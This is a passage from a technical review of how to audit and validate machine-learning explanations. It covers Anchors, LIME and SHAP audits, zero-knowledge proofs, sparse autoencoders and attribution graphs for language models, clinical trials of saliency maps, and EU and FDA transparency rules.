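An auditor can check Anchors explanations on tables with few columns, where the method looks for large regions. As in the soft-stability test, 150 samples are enough for an estimate within 0.1 of the true value with 90 percent probability. Here the samples are other applicants in the same region, so if the region covers 5 percent of applicants, the auditor needs about 3,000 decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's statement that groups of users are "never" in a position to audit explanations is therefore too strong for such tables. For images, Anchors builds its regions by combining pixels from different pictures, so almost no real photograph falls inside one.

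Gradient explanations produce a heatmap without a stated region, so the provider would have to specify one before an auditor could test anything. SHAP falls outside the framework because its scores correspond to neither a region nor a local rule, so the bounds do not show whether it is easier or harder to audit. Even a correct SHAP score may not answer the user's question.

Passing the audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient. In the duplicate blood test example, a rule that names the wrong column still has a local loss of zero, so it passes.

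### Choosing the queries

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access, but don't specify what kind. An auditor who could choose the inputs could generate 150 of them inside a region and ask for the model's decisions, instead of waiting for real applicants to fall into it. The number of queries would then no longer depend on the region's size. But some generated applicants may be unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the error on them may differ from the error on real ones.

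*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that a single query can reveal whether a linear classifier uses a certain feature, if the provider answers truthfully. The auditor asks for a counterfactual, which here means the nearest input with a different label. The shortest path to a flat boundary is at a right angle to it, so the change from the input to the counterfactual is proportional to the weights. If the weights are 3, 0 and 4, the second feature stays the same, which shows that the model ignores it. Anchors explanations may not reduce the number of queries in the worst case, although typical ones did in the paper's experiments.

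The single-query result depends on trust. A dishonest provider could return a counterfactual that leaves the feature unchanged even though the model uses it.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of queries an auditor needs to compare how a model treats different groups. The number needed grows with the complexity of the possible comparisons, even if the auditor chooses each query herself.

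### Seeing inside the model

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far extra data can make up for limited access. In one experiment, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Neural networks were trained to detect this and tested on small classifiers that were not used in training. With access only to the classifiers' decisions, detection stayed at chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), whether the training used one query per classifier or 1,400. Adding the raw class score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer a further 0.05.

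Data mattered more when the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With large enough detection networks, going from 4 to 100 queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by at most 0.03. Goyal and colleagues did not test explanations, and other auditing methods might do better with the same resources. Their results suggest that the kind of access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can measure local loss from decisions alone, but may need internal data to check whether the reported decisions came from the model for those inputs.

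An auditor who has the model's weights and the explainer's settings, including its random seed, can recompute the explanation and compare it with the one the applicant received. This check requires no data from other applicants. She can also run a verifier to prove that the decision stays the same throughout a region of inputs.

Bressan and colleagues prove that even an auditor who knows the classifier completely can need a large sample to estimate its average decision in each region, because that average depends on which inputs occur in practice. Access to the training data helps, but a region with one billionth of the data will usually contain no other image from a training set of 200,000.

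Even an auditor with full access can lack the computing power to check an explanation. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (Li, 2026) considers decisions that can change as new facts emerge. For example, a lender approves an applicant with a stable income and low debt, rejects her after learning of a recent default, and approves her again once she has a guarantor. Even with a complete list of the model's rules, checking that certain facts guarantee approval whatever else emerges is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But in simplified credit, income and medical tables with 6 to 12 fields, two to four facts were enough to guarantee a decision, and Li could check every possibility.

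### Proof that an explanation was computed as stated

A provider that wants to keep its weights secret can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the private data behind it. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built such a system for LIME in *ExpProof*. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Each explanation then comes with a proof that the provider used the committed model for both the prediction and the explanation, and that it ran the agreed version of LIME correctly.

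LIME draws random samples, so a provider could rerun it until it got a convenient explanation. To prevent this, the provider commits to one random number in advance and the customer supplies another with her query. The two numbers together determine the samples. The provider also supplies a solution to LIME's regression, and the system checks that its error is close enough to the lowest possible, so the proof doesn't have to repeat the whole regression.

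The tests used networks with two layers of 16 neurons, tables with 14 to 23 features, and 300 samples per explanation. Creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. A customer can therefore check her own explanation without collecting anyone else's.

The proof shows only that the provider followed the procedure, so LIME may still describe the model badly. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect a model trained to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. A proof of training could help, and *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. It proves that the provider trained the model with the stated algorithm on a dataset it had committed to, but not that the dataset was representative or unbiased.

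Researchers have extended proofs of individual predictions to much larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a version of the language model DeepSeek-V3 that can generate proofs of its outputs, and the size of these proofs does not depend on the size of the model. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, creating such proofs for the most advanced models still costs orders of magnitude too much for commercial use. Proving an explanation would cost even more, since a LIME explanation with 300 samples requires proof of 300 predictions.

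## Surrogate explanations of large language models

Feature attribution can score the words in a large language model's prompt, but it does not show the steps between the prompt and the answer. To study those steps, researchers fit a simpler model to the network's internal activity and use it to explain them. This simpler model is a surrogate, like the one LIME fits, so it can match the original poorly or differ each time it is fitted.

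### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers $h$. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, probably because the model has to store more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list as a sum:

$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

Here, a feature is a learned direction $d_i$ inside the model, not a word or pixel of the input. The number $z_i$ measures how active the feature is, and $e$ is the error. Training keeps the error small and most of the $z_i$ at zero, so out of many thousands of features, only a few dozen or a few hundred are active at once. A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

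An SAE describes the model's state at one layer, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder approximates one step of that computation. It reads the input of an MLP, the block in each layer that processes every token separately, and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with this transcoder gives a replacement model that keeps the original's attention layers.

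### Reading a graph off the replacement model

To explain the output for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add each MLP's reconstruction error back in as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. The links between features are then linear, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ in the attribution graph is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

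where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the input to $t$ rises per unit of that activation. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If a feature receives 1.2 and 0.3 from two other features and 0.5 from an error, its input is 2.0, and a quarter of that is unexplained. A pruning program then removes about nine in ten nodes, at the cost of about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

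In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from those features to the output.

With the transcoder's errors included, the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input. The match is not evidence that the features are right, because the errors supply whatever the features miss, and even a transcoder with no active features would produce the same match.

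### How closely the replacement matches

A more informative test is to run the replacement model without the errors. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement had 10 million features and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The normalised reconstruction error was 11.5 percent for this replacement and 21.7 percent for a 30-million-feature replacement of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model.

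They also measure how much of a graph the errors account for. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. A representative graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower than completeness because losses compound along a path. If a fifth of every input is error, 64 percent of the influence survives two steps and 41 percent survives four. Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths, so less influence is lost.

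Newer figures are higher, but they come from small models or narrow tasks. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. The prompts all came from a few memory tasks, so this figure does not contradict Anthropic's 50 percent on varied text.

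### What the error means for a conclusion

An error node has no incoming edges, so the graph cannot be traced back past it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

Freezing the attention also leaves steps out of the graph. When asked in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". In the graph, this answer came from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", and nothing showed how the model knew that 1945 was correct. A step missing from a graph may still be present in the model, in an error, in the attention or among the pruned nodes, so a developer cannot use such a graph to conclude that a model did *not* consider something.

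Claims that the model used a feature are easier to check, by suppressing that feature in the original model and measuring what changes. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement and original models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so short paths through a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

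Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. For a prompt about capitals, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain of Copenhagen features into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this would be unfaithful if the original model contains the longer chain.

### Randomisation tests

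In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the weight test for saliency maps to SAEs, but compared quality scores instead of the explanations themselves. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the trained model and on three versions with random weights, one of which kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token.

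They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart for the smallest model.

A network with random weights can score this well because its activations still depend on the input word. A feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to explain and predict, whether or not the model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that features of random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features of trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. They claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs find more than this in trained models.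 According to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks replied that the results are valid but partly due to the scoring procedure.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE and left the language model alone. In some versions they fixed the feature directions at random values, or kept them close to random starting values. In another they fixed the weights that decide when a feature is active. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

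| Measure | Partly random SAE | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits of the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison somewhat overstates how well random directions perform, because directions that stay "close" need only a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting values. They can turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to learn a good deal in a space with 2,304 dimensions.

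Testing SAEs on data with known features avoids this problem. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 directions, some of which appeared much more often than others. The four types of SAE they tested all explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent. So a small reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

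*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using a random network as a standard null hypothesis, so that a finding counts only if it is clearly stronger in the trained model. For probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

### Whether features and circuits recur

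Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly all runs, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

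Removing unstable features hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region in every run, but which individual features a user gets depends partly on the seed. In three dimensions, for example, one run could learn the axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another $(2,2,-1)/3$, $(-1,2,2)/3$ and $(2,-1,2)/3$. Both sets span the same space, but no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none of them would count as recurring.

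Instability also grows with the number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8 percent of features had a match in another run for SAEs with 512 features, 87.0 percent for 4,096 and 54.5 percent for 32,768, though the largest also allowed more features to be active at once. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3 percent for an SAE with 15 features. Attribution graphs may also be unstable, since they need millions of features to match the original model well, but none of these studies measured the cross-layer transcoders used to build them.

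Small changes to the prompt can also change which features are active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made prompts gradually more specific, for instance by adding adjectives to a noun. Some features that had been active became inactive, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. A label such as "dog" therefore does not cover every mention of a dog. This need not be an error, since the model may represent a heavily described noun differently.

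Other researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, without using SAEs or transcoders. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on resampled data and compared the circuits' connections using the Jaccard index (intersection over union). The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 0.80.

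Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. For one task on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings gave circuits with 10 and 28 connections, of which three were shared, for an index of 0.086. Both circuits agreed with the full model on about 80 percent of inputs, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

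### Incompatible explanations of one model

More data can reduce sampling noise, but not ambiguity in the criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with an average of 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. This search found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms.

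These are rival explanations of a single model, not differences between equally accurate models. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. A language model is vastly larger but is also trained to do far more, so the experiment does not show how ambiguous its explanations are.

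The ambiguity matters more to a developer who disables a circuit to stop a behaviour than to someone who only wants to predict the model's outputs. A second circuit may still produce the behaviour, while any explanation that predicts well is enough for prediction.

### Building explainable parts into the model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained the explanation together with the model. Their Steerling-8B has a layer of labelled concepts just before the output. In simplified form, the score of a possible next token $y$ is

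$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k \,(v_k \cdot w_y) + u \cdot w_y$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $v_k$ is its direction, $w_y$ contains the output weights for $y$, and $u$ is whatever the labelled concepts do not cover. The sum is exact because the model itself computes the score this way. Training also hides random tokens and has the model fill them in, so a hidden word is familiar to the model, unlike a grey patch to an ordinary image classifier.

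Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer carried a small penalty that stayed fixed with scale, and the models' interpretability scores improved. Steerling-8B, which devotes 4 percent of its parameters to the concept layer, came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Labeling may be the larger burden, since the team had to build a system that annotated over a trillion tokens with some 33,000 concepts.

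The exact sum covers only the last step. It shows that a concept raised a word's score, but not how the earlier layers computed that concept. A concept can also carry information that its label leaves out. The approach does not help explain existing models.

### Which bounds carry over

Bounds that rely on sampling carry over best to large language models, because the number of samples does not depend on the size of the model. Jin and colleagues measured soft stability on text classifiers. A sample of 150 prompts, as in their certificate, would also give a rough estimate of how often a replacement model agrees with the original. The estimate holds only for prompts like those sampled, and for long answers someone must first define what counts as agreement.

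The bounds on gradients do not work well for language models. They assume that the input can change by a tiny amount, but a word can only be replaced by another word. The bounds could apply to the word embeddings, but they were already useless for a ten-layer example. Exact verification is difficult even for image classifiers much smaller than any modern language model.

The impossibility theorem for SHAP and Integrated Gradients does not apply directly to an attribution graph, because each edge contains a slope at the prompt itself. However, that slope is the surrogate's, with its attention frozen, and may differ from the original model's.

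Outside audits are even more limited for large language models. An auditor without access to the model needs other cases in the region an explanation covers to test it, but an attribution graph covers only a single prompt. If she has the weights, she can suppress a feature and check the graph's prediction directly.

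## What variable explanations mean for safety-critical use

An unstable or unfaithful explanation causes harm when someone acts on it. A doctor who judges predictions by whether the saliency map looks right may accept a wrong prediction or reject a correct one. A developer may release a model that relies on a spurious cue because the cue didn't show up in the model's saliency maps.

Tuning can produce two chest X-ray models with nearly the same accuracy but very different explanation maps. Suppose each model is right on 90 of 100 X-rays, and a doctor follows a prediction only when its map looks right to her. If 60 percent of the first model's maps look right, whether or not the prediction is correct, she follows 54 correct predictions and 6 wrong ones. If only 10 percent of the second model's maps look right, again regardless of correctness, she follows 9 correct predictions and 1 wrong one.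 In both cases, 90 percent of the predictions she follows are correct, the same as if she had ignored the maps, but she rejects 36 correct predictions with the first model and 81 with the second. The maps help her spot errors only if they look right more often for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

### When the map and the prediction disagree

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once*, gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, with advice from a model that was right 70 percent of the time. The advice came alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, or with both. Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was. Like human alignment, clinical correctness does not imply faithfulness. The ratings gave four kinds of case:

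| | Prediction wrong | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation clinically poor | Revealing: the error is easier to notice | Confusing: the doctor may reject good advice |
| Explanation clinically good | Misleading: the doctor may accept bad advice | Convincing: the doctor accepts good advice |

Accuracy in the misleading and confusing cases was 4.9 points lower with saliency maps than without any explanation. Written explanations had a stronger effect in the misleading cases, where participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice. Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly, so reporting only the average would have hidden these effects. Participants also judged the model with saliency maps to be 17 percent less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the same classifier made both sets of predictions.

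These results complicate the use of human alignment as a goal. Tuning a model's maps toward radiologists' masks could make its correct predictions more convincing, but it could also hide errors by making the maps for wrong predictions look plausible. A developer who tunes maps this way should check the maps for correct and wrong predictions separately.

### Clinicians and biased models

The best-known trial of explanations for biased models is Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and X-rays. Each clinician read two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.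 Accuracy without the model was 73.0 percent:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall with explanations in an argument against relying on them, but the fall was slightly larger without them.

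University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could see this warning and still did not recover the lost accuracy, so a lack of faithfulness does not seem to have been the main problem.

Newer studies mostly test written explanations, which tend to make people follow advice whether or not it is right. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. They did not help participants override wrong advice, which participants did in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them.

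*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a larger difference for citations, which also give a reader grounds for an answer. Physicians who had been wrong on their own adopted the model's correct advice 77 percent of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 34 percent when it had none. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92 percent when it had none. The study compared answers that happened to have citations with answers that did not, so other differences between the answers may explain part of the gap.

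Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations from a language model raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right, more than any other kind of explanation. They also made lay people more likely to trust the AI when it was wrong, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice.

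Reviews have found no consistent benefit from adding explanations to medical AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of performance. Explanations improved results in five, made no difference in six and made them worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding SmoothGrad maps as explanations raised it to 88.5 percent, but the further gain was not significant.

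### How correct an explanation has to be

These trials compare having an explanation with having none, or good explanations with bad ones. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much correctness people need by varying it in steps. The study used irregular curves of 200 points, each with a peak or a valley hidden in a stretch of 30 points. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether the stretch held a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked the stretch. To make the explanation less correct, Baer and colleagues moved the heatmap sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55 percent of the stretch.

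Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50 percent. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used:

| Correctness of the explanation | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
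| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Baer and colleagues found that participants were significantly less accurate when explanations were 70 or 55 percent correct than when they were 100 percent correct. They could rule out a further loss of ten points or more between 70 and 55 percent, probably because most participants were already close to guessing. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive, since the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The study therefore does not show that 85 percent correctness is good enough.

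Raising a faithfulness score may therefore not help users if the explanations are still not faithful enough for people to learn from. Even fully correct explanations helped only some participants, while others stayed near 50 percent accuracy. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked the participants' accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to detect bad explanations.

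The percentages do not apply directly to X-rays. Baer and colleagues used artificial curves so nobody could rely on prior knowledge, whereas a doctor can compare a map with what she sees in the image. They also measured whether people could predict the AI, not whether they followed it when it was wrong.

### What the rules require

Jabbour and colleagues ran their trial partly because regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the harm from model errors. Current rules still ask for transparency in general terms.

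The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies most AI-based medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment as high-risk. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override that output, and stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine). Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy measures in the instructions.

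Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. It covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list, so a patient generally could not demand an explanation under Article 86 from a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier.

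The Act originally set the high-risk requirements to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital should confirm which date applies to its device.

European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that such rights offer weak guarantees because they do not require explanations to be faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice came closer to requiring this in February 2025, when it ruled in a case about an automated credit check that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A generic or invented justification would not meet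 that standard, but the court did not say how to test whether a SHAP score or a saliency map does.

In the United States, software that analyses medical images counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles for machine-learning devices. These emphasise how well the human and the AI perform together. Their 2024 transparency principles recommend telling users about a device's performance, limitations and known biases and, where possible, the logic behind its output.

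None of these texts sets a measurable standard for how faithful or stable an explanation must be. A manufacturer could meet the transparency requirements with an untested heatmap, although the duty to let users interpret the output correctly gives a regulator grounds to ask for evidence.

### Interpretable models or validated opaque ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a points score. As Leonelli summarises Rudin's objections, explanations added afterwards are unstable and often unfaithful, and they offer no formal accountability. A simple surrogate that agrees with the original model on 90 percent of cases is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a user may not know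 which cases those are. The explanation of a points score is the calculation itself, so it cannot be unfaithful.

Rudin also argues that interpretable models are often just as accurate on tables with meaningful columns. Where that holds for a hospital's data, there is little reason to choose the opaque model. But equally accurate interpretable models can use different columns, as in the duplicate blood test example. The hospital can see which column its model uses, but it still has to decide whether that column is the right one.

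Interpretable models are harder to build for images and language. Leonelli points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree, so he proposes putting a readable model between the language model and the decision. In his example, a language model extracts facts such as income and residency from an application for benefits. A Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by stated probabilities, then works out whether the applicant qualifies. The applicant could challenge a particular variable or link. But Leonelli considers the translation from text into variables the least certain part of the design, and an error there would give the readable model the wrong facts.

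The opposing view is that developers should keep the accurate model and test it thoroughly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that common explanation methods may not achieve their aims for individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation. However, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well in ordinary validation. The COVID-19 classifiers that relied on laterality markers are an example. Testers need data from other hospitals or edited images to find such faults, and explanations can suggest which edits to try.

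*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations can help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, even though they cannot reliably reveal spurious correlations. It cites a study in which teams of radiologists and an AI identified lung lesions 4.7 points more accurately with saliency masks than with the AI's output alone.

For image classifiers, the evidence favours validating the model and using explanations mainly for debugging. A developer can test an explanation by changing the image and running the model again, so a misleading one wastes only a single experiment. A doctor with a patient waiting usually has no time for that test. Some explanations help doctors, but trial results vary too much for a hospital to assume that its own explanations will.

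Hiding doubtful predictions is another option, but it also needs testing. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions lowered treatment accuracy from 62 to 50 percent. Hiding them recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients without a treatment they needed. The researchers knew which predictions were wrong, while a hospital's system would have to estimate this.

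### A chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital plans to use a DenseNet-121 classifier for pneumonia and show doctors its Grad-CAM maps. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist is a good starting point because it makes clear which model and explainer the results apply to.

The first items cover the model, its training data, the exact score that the map explains, and how the software displays the map. The display is easy to overlook, but if the software rescales every map to make its highest value bright red, a map based on weak evidence looks as striking as one based on strong evidence. The middle items cover the explainer's settings, such as the baseline, the number of samples and the random seed. Grad-CAM uses no baseline or random samples, so for these items the hospital mainly needs to state which layer the map comes from.

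The last items are at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness, one measure of stability, and the known failure modes. One failure mode of Grad-CAM is its coarse grid, which had only 7 by 7 cells in Kayser and colleagues' model.

Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It sets no pass marks, and none of its items requires a test with users or says when to repeat a measurement. For this classifier, the hospital or the manufacturer should report at least the following:

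| Measurement | What it supports | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity on the hospital's own X-rays, by scanner and patient group | The predictions are accurate enough at this hospital | New weights, scanner or patient mix, and at regular intervals |
| Change in prediction after swapping markers or adding a single finding | The model does not rely on the cues tested | New weights or a new source of images |
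| Change in the map after randomising the weights | The map depends on what the model learned | New weights or explainer settings |
| Effect on the prediction of realistic edits inside and outside the highlighted area | The map highlights evidence that the model uses | New weights or explainer settings |
| Similarity of maps after slight noise or recompression | Doctors can compare maps from similar images | New weights, explainer settings or image processing |
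| Radiologists' ratings of maps, separately for correct and wrong predictions | The look of a map helps to spot errors | New weights, explainer settings or patient mix |
| Doctors' accuracy alone, with the prediction, and with the prediction and map | The map improves decisions | New weights, display or group of users |

Every row lists new weights because retraining can change the maps without changing the accuracy. The FDA lets manufacturers agree in advance on planned updates and the tests for each one, which could include these measurements. A stability certificate would add a guarantee for particular images, but it would also lapse when the weights change. Most of the tests require running the model on chosen images, so a hospital that can't do this has to get the results from the manufacturer.

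Testing for spurious cues should not depend on doctors noticing them in saliency maps. Cooke and colleagues point out that experts have to review large sets of these maps by hand to find a shortcut. Testing with edited X-rays avoids this review, but it can miss cues that nobody thought to edit.

Results from one hospital may not apply at another. In an experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, 20 operators scanned the same five patients by ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the operator. The sample is tiny and X-rays are more standardised than ultrasound, but the way staff take an image can evidently matter as much as the model.

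The same review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from correct to incorrect as well as corrections. Suppose doctors at the hospital get 150 of 200 readings right on their own:

| | Errors corrected | New errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 18 | 6 | 81% |
| Prediction and map | 22 | 14 | 79% |

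The doctors do better with the prediction and the map than the 75 percent they score on their own. But they do slightly better still with the prediction alone, and adding the map more than doubles the number of new errors. The hospital would not see this if it tested only the complete system.

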